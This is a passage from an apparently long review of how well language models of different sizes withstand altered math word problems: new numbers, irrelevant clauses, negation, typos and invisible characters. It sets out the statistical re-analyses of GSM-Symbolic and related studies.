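Small models may also have a specific weakness in long problems. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) joined pairs of school problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. Most models did worse on the pairs than expected from their results on the separate questions, and the gap was larger in smaller models. This is a weakness in longer reasoning, not sensitivity to surface details such as names and numbers.

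The contrast between new numbers and extra clauses is clearer in Qwen3, a newer family. *MathRobust-LV* reports a preliminary experiment on five sizes of Qwen3 using the GSM-Symbolic questions. The baseline is the GSM8K test set, which the paper labels "GSM1k", and the relative drops are calculated from the paper's scores.

| Qwen3 model | GSM8K test set | New names and numbers | P2 | Relative drop, new numbers | Relative drop, P2 |
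|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 75.0% | 72.1% | 33.4% | 3.9% | 55% |
| 1.7 billion | 89.8% | 87.5% | 71.1% | 2.6% | 21% |
| 4 billion | 95.0% | 91.3% | 83.1% | 3.9% | 13% |
| 8 billion | 94.7% | 91.5% | 87.9% | 3.4% | 7% |
| 14 billion | 96.3% | 93.9% | 89.4% | 2.4% | 7% |

With new names and numbers, all five models lose between 2% and 4% of their score, with no clear trend by size. With two extra clauses, the loss shrinks from over half to 7% as the models get larger. Pooling the two tests would show a large improvement in robustness with size but hide that nearly all of it is on the harder problems.

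The same experiment gives some reason to doubt that Phi models become less robust as they grow. In the next generation, Phi-4-mini's score (3.8 billion parameters) fell from 89.2% to 86.5% with new names and numbers, while Phi-4's (14.7 billion) fell only from 95.1% to 94.5%. The larger model did better on every measure, which reverses the pattern in Phi-3.

### The irrelevant clause

The result that attracted the most attention came from GSM-NoOp, the version in which each question includes a statement that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In the kiwi problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. OpenAI's o1-preview made a similar mistake on a problem about a shopper buying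 school supplies at today's prices, taking 10% off the bill because the question included the detail that prices were 10% lower last year.

| Model | Originals | With an irrelevant clause | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 46.0% | 15.7% | 30.3 points | 66% | 0.22 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 87.0% | 22.3% | 64.7 points | 74% | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 92.0% | 30.0% | 62.0 points | 67% | 0.04 |
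| Phi-3 mini | 85.0% | 18.0% | 67.0 points | 79% | 0.04 |
| Phi-3 small | 89.0% | 24.5% | 64.5 points | 72% | 0.04 |
| Phi-3 medium | 89.0% | 29.4% | 59.6 points | 67% | 0.05 |

The larger Gemma 2 models get more of the NoOp questions right, but they don't lose a smaller share of their original score. In Phi-3, the share lost falls with size, from 79% to 67%. The test with new numbers showed the reverse, with the relative drop falling with size in Gemma 2 but not in Phi-3. The NoOp questions also contain new numbers, but the order of the models in each family stays the same when the loss is measured from the GSM-Symbolic scores instead of the originals.

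Mirzadeh and colleagues report a drop of "up to 65%", which they attribute to Phi-3 mini. That model scored 83.7% on the full GSM8K test set and 18.0% on GSM-NoOp, so the reported drop is in percentage points. As a share of its original score, the model lost 78%. The researchers also say that newer models declined more than older ones, but this is partly because the older models started with lower scores and had fewer points to lose. The first-generation Gemma model with 2 billion parameters fell from 11.0% to 4.1%, losing only 7 points but 63% of its score.

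Whether the models were wrong to use the extra clause is disputed. Someone who mentions five small kiwis may want them left out of the count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and two newer models. Apple had not released the NoOp questions, so the experiment used 945 new ones, each with a distracting clause written by Claude Opus 4.6. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 questions whose clauses it judged truly irrelevant. On those, accuracy fell by no more than 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

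The filter may have removed clauses that were distracting but unambiguous, as well as ambiguous ones. One rejected clause gave last month's sale price, which a reader who knows which price applies can safely ignore. It resembles the remark about last year's prices that misled o1-preview. With Claude Opus as the judge, the filter kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Much of the NoOp loss therefore probably reflects different readings of the question, at least for a model as strong as GPT-4o. Without the original questions, nobody outside Apple can check how much of the loss for Gemma 2 and Phi-3 has the same cause.

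### Pattern matching as an explanation

To explain all these results, Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data" instead of reasoning logically. On this view, a model matches each question to the closest problems and solution steps in its training data, and its accuracy falls when a change in the question makes the match worse. The training problems presumably contained little irrelevant information, so a model learns to turn every statement into an operation. For example, Mirzadeh and colleagues observed that models often multiplied when a problem included the word "discount", whatever the context.

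The paper supports this view with several further tests. Changing only the names altered scores less than changing the numbers did. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question, without the distracting clause, did not generally restore its accuracy on GSM-NoOp, though some weaker models improved a great deal. Training Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 problems with one added clause helped it slightly on P1 but not on P2.

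By the standard Mirzadeh and colleagues set for genuine reasoning, a true reasoner given versions of a question that differ only in names should solve all of them or none. Gemma 2 9B did not behave this way. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the standard leaves no room for careless slips, which they expect to be very rare in people who solve such simple problems on paper. The ICLR Blogposts article responds that some variation between versions is normal, because a model can set up a problem correctly and still make a mistake in the arithmetic.

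*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) raises a different limitation, which is that such critiques describe a model's behaviour without locating the failure in its internal computation. The pattern-matching explanation also doesn't firmly predict how size affects robustness. Mirzadeh and colleagues allow that models can match abstract reasoning steps as well as wording, so a larger model might lose less accuracy on altered problems just because it matches more abstract patterns.

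## The 2026 re-run of GSM-Symbolic and the size of the statistical noise

In 2026, Długosz and colleagues repeated the GSM-Symbolic test on 20 of the original 25 models, using the same 100 original questions, 5,000 altered versions and prompt. They left out OpenAI's four models, mainly because of cost, and Phi-3 small, which they could not run on their hardware. They found that only eight of the 20 models lost more accuracy than chance would produce. The trend with model size in the published Gemma 2 scores did not reappear in the re-run.

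### A separate difficulty for each question

Fifty versions of one question are not fifty independent tests. A model that cannot follow the reasoning in one version will probably fail most of the others, so the 5,000 answers carry much less information than answers to 5,000 unrelated questions would. Długosz and colleagues handle this with a mixed-effects logistic model, a regression for right-or-wrong outcomes that come in groups. They fit it separately to each language model's answers:

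log odds of a correct answer = *a* + *u*ₜ + *b* × *V*

The equation uses log odds because they can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The constant *a* is the log odds for the original question from a template of average difficulty. The term *u*ₜ adjusts for how much easier or harder template *t* is than average. These terms are assumed to follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a width estimated from the data. *V* is 0 for an original question and 1 for an altered one, so *b* is the change in log odds from original to altered, and *e*ᵇ is the odds ratio.

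For the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the estimated odds ratio is 0.60. On a template that the model solves 90% of the time, the odds of a correct answer fall from 9 to 5.4, and accuracy falls to 84%. On one that it solves 99.9% of the time, accuracy falls only to 99.8%. Many templates are very easy for Gemma 2 9B and others are very hard, so an odds ratio of 0.60 lowers its overall accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points.

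Długosz and colleagues check how much the estimate depends on the choice of questions by drawing 100 templates at random from the 100, with replacement. Some templates appear more than once and others not at all, and each comes with its original and all 50 versions. They refit the model and repeat the procedure 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting odds ratios is the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The P value is twice the share of refits that fall on the less common side of "no effect". By convention, a result is statistically significant if its P value is below 0.05.

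Długosz and colleagues first used a quicker method that fits the model once and assumes normally distributed errors. It sometimes failed to converge, and reviewers asked for further checks. Across all their experiments, the two methods disagreed about significance in 14 of 132 cases. With the quicker one, ten models would have been significant instead of eight.

### Eight models out of twenty

Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) had the largest loss, falling from 60.0% to 39.7%. The other seven are the base versions of Gemma 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B; the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B, Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral 7B v0.1; and Mathstral, a Mistral model trained for mathematics. Twenty tests at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average even if no model is affected. After a standard correction for this (the Holm method), only Phi-2's loss remains significant.

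The other models may still lose accuracy. Nineteen of the 20 scored lower on the altered questions, and the average loss over all 20 was 5.3 points. However, the 20 results are not independent, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happen to be slightly easier than their altered versions, all the models will appear to lose accuracy.

The next table shows the re-run's results for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Phi-3 models, with the published drops for comparison. Each row is based on 100 original questions and 5,000 altered ones. The odds ratios come from the mixed-effects model, so they are not comparable with ratios calculated from overall accuracies.

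| Model | Originals | Altered | Drop | Published drop | Relative drop | Odds ratio (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 42.0% | 41.8% | 0.2 points | 5.9 points | 0.4% | 0.99 (0.52–1.86) | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 86.0% | 82.6% | 3.4 points | 7.9 points | 4.0% | 0.60 (0.18–1.31) | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 90.0% | 87.6% | 2.4 points | 3.7 points | 2.7% | 0.58 (0.14–1.81) | 0.38 |
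| Phi-3 mini, 3.8 billion | 80.0% | 78.7% | 1.3 points | 4.3 points | 1.6% | 0.85 (0.38–1.76) | 0.71 |
| Phi-3 medium, 14 billion | 91.0% | 88.2% | 2.8 points | 6.5 points | 3.1% | 0.56 (0.13–1.56) | 0.30 |

None of the five drops is statistically significant. Gemma 2's relative drop shrank steadily with size in the published scores, but in the re-run the smallest Gemma 2 model has the smallest drop on every measure. Phi-3 medium drops more than Phi-3 mini, as in the original study, but two models would fall in the same order half the time by chance.

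In the first Gemma family, whether the smaller or larger model loses more accuracy depends on which pair is tested. Among the base models, the smaller one lost more, with the 2-billion-parameter model falling from 19.0% to 12.0% and the 7-billion-parameter model only from 48.0% to 47.7%. Among the instruction-tuned models, the larger one lost more percentage points, falling from 31.0% to 22.8% while the smaller one fell from 10.0% to 7.5%.

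### Why the two runs disagree

The two studies' scores differ by up to 22 points on the original questions and 27 points on the altered ones, and the drops in score from original to altered questions differ by up to 24 points. These three maximum differences all occur in base models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B) whose published rows share figures with the instruction-tuned versions, so they are most likely due to copying errors in the published table.

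The re-run also affects an earlier critique. The ICLR Blogposts article applied Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, to the published scores. It found no significant change in 21 of the 25 models, a significant loss in three (Gemma 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1) and a significant gain in Llama 3 8B. The re-run confirms the losses in Phi-2 and the Mistral model, but Gemma 7B's score barely drops, and Llama 3 8B's falls by 7.6 points instead of rising by 13.6.

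The scores of the five models in the table changed by up to 5 points on the original questions and 5.7 on the altered ones, although the questions should have been identical, so copying errors are not an obvious explanation. Długosz and colleagues think the main cause is probably a difference in model versions. Developers can update the files they post on Hugging Face, where both teams' open models are available, and Mirzadeh and colleagues did not record which versions they used. Small differences in the prompt, such as a trailing space, or in how the software generates text could also contribute.

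The confidence intervals don't include this kind of variation. They come from resampling the templates, which shows how scores might vary with other questions but not with another version of the model or the prompt. Phi-3 medium's score on 5,000 altered questions rose from 82.5% to 88.2% between the studies, about as much as the whole drop Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported for it.

### How precise is a drop based on 100 questions?

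If a model answers 92 of 100 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 100), or 2.7 points. The ICLR Blogposts article uses a more refined measure of this uncertainty, the Wilson interval, which here runs from 85% to 96%. Gemma 2 27B scored 92% on the original questions in the first study, and its published score of 88.3% on the altered questions is well inside that interval.

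This calculation ignores that every altered question corresponds to an original. A paired comparison would cancel out differences in difficulty between templates, and the published data allow a simple one. Each of the 50 altered sets contains one version of every template. If the originals are no easier than the altered versions, they are in effect a 51st set, and their score should usually lie within two standard deviations of the average of the other 50.

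In the re-run, the standard deviation between sets ranges from 1.9 to 3.1 points for the five models in the table. Gemma 2 27B has the largest drop relative to this spread, at 1.25 standard deviations. For Gemma 2 9B, the method gives a P value of about 0.26, close to the 0.23 from the mixed-effects model.

The same check on the published scores gives more mixed results, with drops of 1.9, 2.6 and 1.4 standard deviations for the three Gemma 2 models, from smallest to largest, and 1.5, 2.0 and 2.3 for Phi-3. So the original study contained some evidence that particular models, such as Gemma 2 9B, score lower on altered questions. Fisher's test did not detect it because the test treats the original and altered questions as unrelated samples.

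The published accuracy drops on GSM-Symbolic contain almost no evidence about the effect of model size. Comparing two models requires combining the errors of both drops. The drops for the Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters differ by 4.2 points, with a standard error of about 4.0. Those for Phi-3 mini and medium differ by 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 4.1. These errors would be somewhat smaller if chance tends to favor both models on the same original problems, but probably not by enough to make either difference convincing.

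Mirzadeh and colleagues reached a different conclusion about significance because they used a one-sample t-test, which compares the average score on the 50 altered sets with the score on the originals and treats the original score as exact. For Gemma 2 27B, dividing the standard deviation of 2.56 points by √50 gives a standard error of 0.36, so the drop of 3.7 points is about ten standard errors. By this test, nearly all the models they examined lose accuracy. But the score on the originals comes from a single set of 100 questions, and ignoring its error leaves out most of the uncertainty.

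In an appendix, they reply to the ICLR Blogposts article and concede that their results are not significant under its assumptions. They reject those assumptions, in particular that a model has some fixed chance of success on every question. Their example is a pupil who always solves primary-school problems and never solves secondary-school ones. On a test with ten of each, this pupil scores exactly 50% every time, whereas the number of heads in 20 coin flips would vary.

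The example is a good argument against treating all questions as equally hard. The mixed-effects model largely addresses this problem by giving each template its own difficulty, and most of the losses are still not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues' all-or-none standard for a true reasoner can show that a language model falls short of the ideal, but not whether a model with 27 billion parameters falls further short than one with 9 billion. Comparing the sizes of those shortfalls requires an estimate of the error.

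### Three sizes in the right order by luck

A steady trend over three sizes is weak evidence when the differences are within the noise, even though it looks more convincing than a difference between two. Suppose three models have the same true drop and their measured drops differ only by chance. The measured drops have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, which are equally likely if the three measurements are equally noisy. The drops would then shrink steadily with size one time in six and show a steady trend in either direction one time in three.

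A spurious trend is more likely if the smallest model has the noisiest score, because that model will then come first or last in the order more often. If it always does, the chance of the predicted order is one in four. This is relevant to Gemma 2, whose smallest model scores between 40% and 50%, where chance variation is greatest.

Testing more families also makes it more likely that at least one will show the predicted order by chance. With four independent families of three sizes each, the probability is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or 52%. Trying several measures of robustness on each family raises this probability further. Testing more sizes per family makes a chance match much less likely, since five models fall into the predicted order by chance only once in 120 times.

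### Larger numbers in the new versions

Besides chance, a shift towards larger numbers in the altered questions could explain an apparent weakness. Długosz and colleagues measured this shift and found that the share of numbers below a given value differs between the original and altered sets by up to 12 percentage points. Their test of this difference treats all the numbers as independent, but numbers from the same template are not, so its very small P value overstates the evidence.

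Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that the range of numbers "does not increase significantly". They explain that they had to widen the ranges slightly because many combinations of numbers fail conditions such as divisibility, and a template would otherwise produce too few versions. They counted the digits in final and intermediate answers, whereas Długosz and colleagues looked at the numbers in the question.

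Długosz and colleagues calculate a number load for each question to separate the effect of larger numbers from that of the alteration itself. They add the base-10 logarithms of all whole numbers written in digits, so each additional digit adds about one. The original toy problem contains 31, 8, 9 and 62, which gives a load of 5.1, while one of its versions contains 71, 47, 30 and 238, which gives 7.4. For Phi-3.5-mini, each additional unit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.74, so this version's higher load alone would roughly halve the odds.

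They then add the number load to the mixed-effects model as a second predictor and fit it to the results of the eight language models with significant losses. Larger numbers significantly reduce accuracy in four of the eight. With the load included, the effect of the alteration is no longer significant in four: Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma 2B and the instruction-tuned Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B.

An effect can lose statistical significance without disappearing. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio moves from 0.33 to 0.59, so larger numbers appear to explain a good part of the loss. For Gemma 2B, the odds ratio hardly changes, moving from 0.42 to 0.49, but the P value rises from 0.03 to 0.08, which is enough to cross the significance threshold.

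A more direct test is to ask the model to write a Python program that does the arithmetic. Phi-2's 20-point loss disappeared under this prompt, with scores of 63.0% on the original questions and 66.6% on the altered ones. Larger numbers no longer had a significant effect in any of the eight models when Python did the calculations. Phi-2's problem therefore seems to be more with arithmetic than with reasoning.

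The results for the other seven models are harder to interpret. Five of the eight models showed no significant loss under any of four alternative prompts, two in ordinary language and two in Python. But Długosz and colleagues chose these eight because their losses were large under the first prompt. Part of any such loss is due to chance, so a second measurement would tend to be smaller even if the new prompt made no difference. Llama 3 8B's score on the original problems also fell from 55% to 21% and 16% under the two prompts in ordinary language, often because it gave no answer. It therefore had much less accuracy to lose on the altered problems.

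The eight models in the re-run include none of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 or Phi-3 models in the table, so the re-run does not show how much arithmetic contributes to any difference between the smaller and larger models in those families.

### More templates, not more versions

Długosz and colleagues tested no model above 27 billion parameters and none newer than those in the original study, and they did not repeat the tests with added or irrelevant clauses. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* covers two newer Claude models and computes intervals by resampling templates, but it focuses on irrelevant clauses. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger set of models in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*. They corrected the 100 templates, translated them into 14 other languages with the help of native speakers, and generated 20 versions of each template in each language, for a total of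 30,000 questions.

They also calculated how precise a model's score in one language is, depending on the number of templates.

| Templates | Standard error, originals | Standard error, altered versions | Rank correlation with all 100 templates, altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.6 points | 7.3 points | 0.96 |
| 20 | 7.5 points | 5.1 points | 0.98 |
| 50 | 4.7 points | 3.2 points | 0.99 |
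| 100 | 3.4 points | 2.3 points | 1 |

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of templates, so halving the 2.3 points would take about 400 templates. Going from 10 versions of each template to 20 removes only 3% of the error, because differences between templates account for 93% of the variance that remains.

Ten templates are enough to rank the models almost correctly by score, since the scores range from about 5% to 95%. Ranking them by how much they lose is far harder, because the losses differ by only a few points. For a drop, the differences in difficulty between templates cancel out, but each template still has only one original. With *k* templates and *n* versions of each, the standard error of a drop is about

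√(*w*(1 + 1/*n*) / *k*)

where *w* is the average of *s*(1 − *s*) over templates and *s* is the model's chance of solving a version of the template. Going from 50 versions to infinitely many would reduce this error by 1%. In the re-run it is about 2.7 points for a typical model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 points between the drops of two models, a study would need about 1,300 templates, nearly the whole GSM8K test set.

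Enevoldsen and colleagues found an average drop of 1.7 points in English, with a 95% interval from a gain of 0.6 to a loss of 4.0. Over all 15 languages the average drop was 3.1 points, and the size of the drop was unrelated to a model's accuracy. Their 15-language averages allow a comparison across more model sizes in each family. The drops and odds ratios below are calculated from those averages. Each average is based on 1,500 original and 30,000 altered questions and has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

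| Model (instruction-tuned) | Originals | Altered | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 6.5% | 5.4% | 1.1 points | 17% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 21.3% | 19.6% | 1.7 points | 8% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57.6% | 52.7% | 4.9 points | 9% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 77.6% | 73.6% | 4.0 points | 5% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 87.3% | 84.6% | 2.7 points | 3% | 0.80 |
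| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 91.7% | 89.1% | 2.6 points | 3% | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 93.6% | 91.2% | 2.4 points | 3% | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 22.7% | 19.5% | 3.2 points | 14% | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 77.1% | 72.3% | 4.8 points | 6% | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90.6% | 88.0% | 2.6 points | 3% | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 93.2% | 91.1% | 2.1 points | 2% | 0.75 |

In both families, the relative drop almost always shrinks as model size increases. The absolute drop first grows and then shrinks, as expected from floor and ceiling effects, and the odds ratio gets slightly worse. Making every question a little harder for every model would produce much the same pattern, so the falling relative drop may reflect only the larger models' higher starting scores. In Qwen3 without its reasoning mode, the relative drop falls from 16% at 0.6 billion parameters (28.0% to 23.5%) to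 2% at 32 billion (92.5% to 90.9%), while the odds ratio is about 0.8 at both sizes.

Testing in 15 languages does not make up for the small number of templates. The problems in each language are translations of the same 100, so an original that happens to be easier than its altered versions is probably easier in every language.

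## Spelling, wording and negation in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3

Spelling mistakes and rewording, unlike the new numbers in GSM-Symbolic, do not change the calculation, so any loss of accuracy comes from how the model reads the text. Experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 suggest that larger models are more robust to such changes, but a comparison of 12 models from several developers found no clear link between size and robustness.

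### Thirteen small changes to arithmetic problems

In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on altered GSM8K problems. They had GPT-4o make one small change at a time and discarded versions that changed too much of the text. They then checked by hand that each problem still had a solution, and corrected the answer where the change affected it. They used 13 kinds of change, with about 100 problems for each.

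Their measure is an "unrobustness" score:

*U* = (100 / *N*) × Σ |*m*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ|

Here *N* is the number of problems, *o*ᵢ is 1 if the model solves the original of problem *i* and 0 if it fails, and *m*ᵢ is the same for the altered version. *U* is the percentage of problems on which the result flips, in either direction. A model with a score of 10 may have lost ten problems out of 100, or lost five and gained five. The arithmetic results include only *U*, not the accuracies before and after alteration, so they do not show how many flips are losses.

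| Change | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling (a letter added, dropped or swapped) | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Capital letters | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Punctuation | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Extra word joined by "and" or "or" | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| Active to passive voice | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Concept (synonym, broader term, idiom or invented word) | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| Added judgement, such as "coldly" | 7 | 5 | 1 |
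| Casual style | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Singlish (Singaporean creole English) | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Old-fashioned words | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Names and objects from other regions | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Shorter or longer text | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 10.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

The 70-billion-parameter model scores lower than the 8-billion one in every row. Over all 13 changes, flips fall from about 140 to 54 out of 1,300, a far larger drop than chance would produce. The differences in single rows are much less certain. For spelling, the 95% interval runs from 5.5 to 17.4 for the smallest model and from 0.6 to 7.0 for the other two. These intervals overlap slightly, though the difference is about 2.4 standard errors.

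From the 70 billion to the 405 billion parameter model, results get worse in seven rows, improve in two and stay the same in four. No row worsens by more than four problems. The total rises from 54 flips to 71, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors, so the largest model could be slightly less robust than the middle one, equally robust or slightly more robust.

Greater accuracy could by itself explain much of the improvement from 8 to 70 billion parameters. Suppose an alteration makes a model answer some fixed share of the problems afresh, with its usual accuracy *A*. Each fresh answer then differs in correctness from the old one with probability 2*A*(1 − *A*). *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two models score 82.8% and 93.6% on the unaltered GSM8K problems. The probability is therefore 28% for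 the smaller model and 12% for the larger, so *U* would fall by a factor of 2.4 even if both models answered the same share of problems afresh. The average in the table falls by a factor of 2.6.

### Does size help only with surface changes?

Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust to surface changes, that this benefit shrinks as models grow, and that deeper changes of meaning remain difficult. The table supports the levelling off, but the contrast between surface and meaning depends almost entirely on negation. Between 8 and 70 billion parameters, the score improves most, from 12 to 1, for changes of concept, which Otmakhova and colleagues class as semantic. This category mixes synonyms with several other substitutions, and a later test of 23 models isolates synonyms. The score for rewriting problems in casual English also falls by ten points, although this changes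 much more of the text than a spelling mistake does.

Negation improves the least in proportion, by 23%, but its fall of five points is larger than those for punctuation, Singlish, old-fashioned words or added judgements. The fall could also be due to chance. The 95% intervals for negation, from the smallest model to the largest, are 15.0 to 31.1, 10.9 to 25.5 and 11.7 to 26.7, so the experiment does not show whether size helps with negation a lot or not at all.

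### Negation can change the correct answer

Negation also differs from the other 12 changes because it often produces a new problem. In one example, a class has 12 boys and 12 girls, a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on the varsity sports team, and the task is to find how many students are not. Four girls and three boys are on the team, so the answer is 24 − 7 = 17. In the altered version, a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are *not* on the team, so the answer is 7.

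Where negation changed the answer to a problem, Otmakhova and colleagues replaced the correct answer, so a model that still gives the original answer counts as wrong. Other forms of negation need not change the answer, since a double negative such as "not unafraid" roughly preserves the meaning. In three of their four classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, negation changed the correct label in 41% to 53% of cases. If it changes a similar share of the arithmetic answers, the negation row combines a test of altered wording with a test of noticing that the problem has changed. When the problem has changed, part of the original method fails, as in a hard perturbation, although the new calculation is easier.

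Otmakhova and colleagues take the failures as a sign of memorisation, but careless reading could also explain them. A model that overlooks the "not" will answer 17 whether or not it has seen the problem before. The revised answers seem mostly sound, since two models trained to reason at length, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, had negation scores of only 7 and 9. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 both scored 15, close to the two larger Llamas. These models differ in many ways, but the results suggest that training for reasoning may help more with negation than increasing model size from 70 to 405 billion parameters.

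### Typing errors, shuffled letters and invisible characters

Zhuo and colleagues damaged the text far more heavily. They ran Qwen3 models of eight sizes on GSM8K, without the long reasoning mode, and altered the problems in three ways:

- **Typing errors.** In each chosen word, a program deletes one inner letter, replaces a character with one that looks similar or is nearby on the keyboard, swaps two neighbours and inserts a random letter. All four errors go into the same word, so "world" can become "w0adl".
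- **Shuffled letters.** The program puts all the letters of each chosen word in random order, which turns "world" into something like "rodlw".
- **Invisible characters.** After every visible character, including spaces, the program inserts one, two or three Unicode control characters that do not appear on screen. The text looks normal to a person, but the model receives the extra characters.

The first two methods apply to 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the words with at least three letters. They leave numerals unchanged, so the quantities remain intact even when a model can't recognize the words around them.

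Accuracy falls faster with some methods than with others. The 32-billion-parameter model scores 95.8% on the originals. With typing errors in 30%, 50%, 70% and 100% of the eligible words, it scores 62.0%, 41.4%, 24.7% and 5.5%. When letters are shuffled in the same proportions of words, it scores 83.0%, 77.1%, 70.7% and 62.2%. Adding one invisible character after each visible one lowers accuracy to 53.6%, and adding two lowers it to 2.9%. Zhuo and colleagues point out that shuffling keeps all of a word's letters, while typing errors remove or replace some of them, losing some information.

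The next table shows the six dense models' accuracy on the altered problems. The relative drop, calculated from the published scores, is in brackets.

| Qwen3 model | Original | Typing errors, 30% of words | Shuffled, 30% of words | Shuffled, all words | One invisible character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 59.0% | 17.2% (71%) | 26.5% (55%) | 0.8% (99%) | 0.5% (99%) |
| 1.7 billion | 77.4% | 30.1% (61%) | 44.8% (42%) | 3.1% (96%) | 0.5% (99%) |
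| 4 billion | 90.9% | 33.1% (64%) | 57.5% (37%) | 7.1% (92%) | 15.1% (83%) |
| 8 billion | 93.2% | 45.9% (51%) | 67.0% (28%) | 14.0% (85%) | 18.8% (80%) |
| 14 billion | 94.7% | 54.0% (43%) | 75.8% (20%) | 26.7% (72%) | 11.7% (88%) |
| 32 billion | 95.8% | 62.0% (35%) | 83.0% (13%) | 62.2% (35%) | 53.6% (44%) |

(For the 4-billion-parameter model, the original score in the test with invisible characters is 89.7%.)

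The relative drop shrinks with each increase in model size when letters are shuffled, and with all but one increase when typing errors are introduced. Most of the differences between neighbouring sizes are well above the standard error of each score, which is at most 1.4 points on the 1,319-question test set.

Differences in starting scores explain little of the trend above 4 billion parameters. The models with 4 and 32 billion parameters are 5 points apart on the original problems but 29 points apart with typing errors in 30% of words. The larger model also has the smaller absolute drop and the higher odds ratio. Below 4 billion, the ranking again depends on the measure. The odds ratio for these typing errors is 0.14 for the smallest model, 0.05 at 4 billion and 0.07 at 32 billion. By this measure, the smallest model looks the most robust of the six.

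The results of Zhuo and colleagues contain exceptions to their claim that larger Qwen3 models are "consistently" more robust. With one invisible character, the 14-billion-parameter model scores below those with 8 and 4 billion. Their example of the trend is also poor, because it compares the dense 32-billion model with a mixture-of-experts model that has 30 billion parameters, of which only about 3 billion are active.

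The largest model, a mixture of experts with 235 billion parameters, falls from 94.8% to 50.3% when 30% of words contain typing errors, which is below the dense models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. With more typing errors, it scores between those two, roughly as expected from its 22 billion active parameters. But when every eligible word is shuffled, it scores 71.6%, better than any of the dense models. Zhuo and colleagues ran this model through its developer's online service and the smaller ones on their own machines, so differences in set-up may have affected the comparison.

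Size may help partly because larger models seem better at recovering a word from its letters. A model normally receives a common word as a single token, but a misspelling often splits it into unfamiliar fragments. In a further test, Zhuo and colleagues imitated this by giving the models correctly spelt problems one character at a time. Accuracy fell from 58.9% to 24.0% for the smallest Qwen3 model, but only from 95.6% to 93.0% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The larger model was therefore more robust on every measure, including the odds ratio. Llama 3.1's accuracy fell from 82.8% to 69.6% at 8 billion parameters and from 93.6% to 88.3% at 70 billion.

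*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) likewise reports that larger models stay more accurate when up to 16 tokens contain typing errors. It starts from questions that each model had answered correctly, which biases the comparison against weak models. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) covers text retrieval, in which a model finds documents that match a search query. Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, larger ones tended to be more robust.

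### Why LANTERN found no clear link with size

In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) tested 12 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four multiple-choice benchmarks. They added typing errors, doubled letters or removed letters in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question. They found no clear correlation between size and robustness, and suggest that training data quality matters more.

| | Otmakhova and colleagues | Zhuo and colleagues | Kodavali and Singh |
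|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion | Qwen3 from 0.6 to 235 billion | 12 models from several families, up to 14 billion |
| Task | School arithmetic | School arithmetic | Multiple-choice questions |
| Spelling noise | Usually one word | Four errors in each of 30% to 100% of eligible words | Typically one error in each of 10% to 50% of words |
| Questions | About 100 per change | 1,319 | From 448 to about 14,000 per benchmark |

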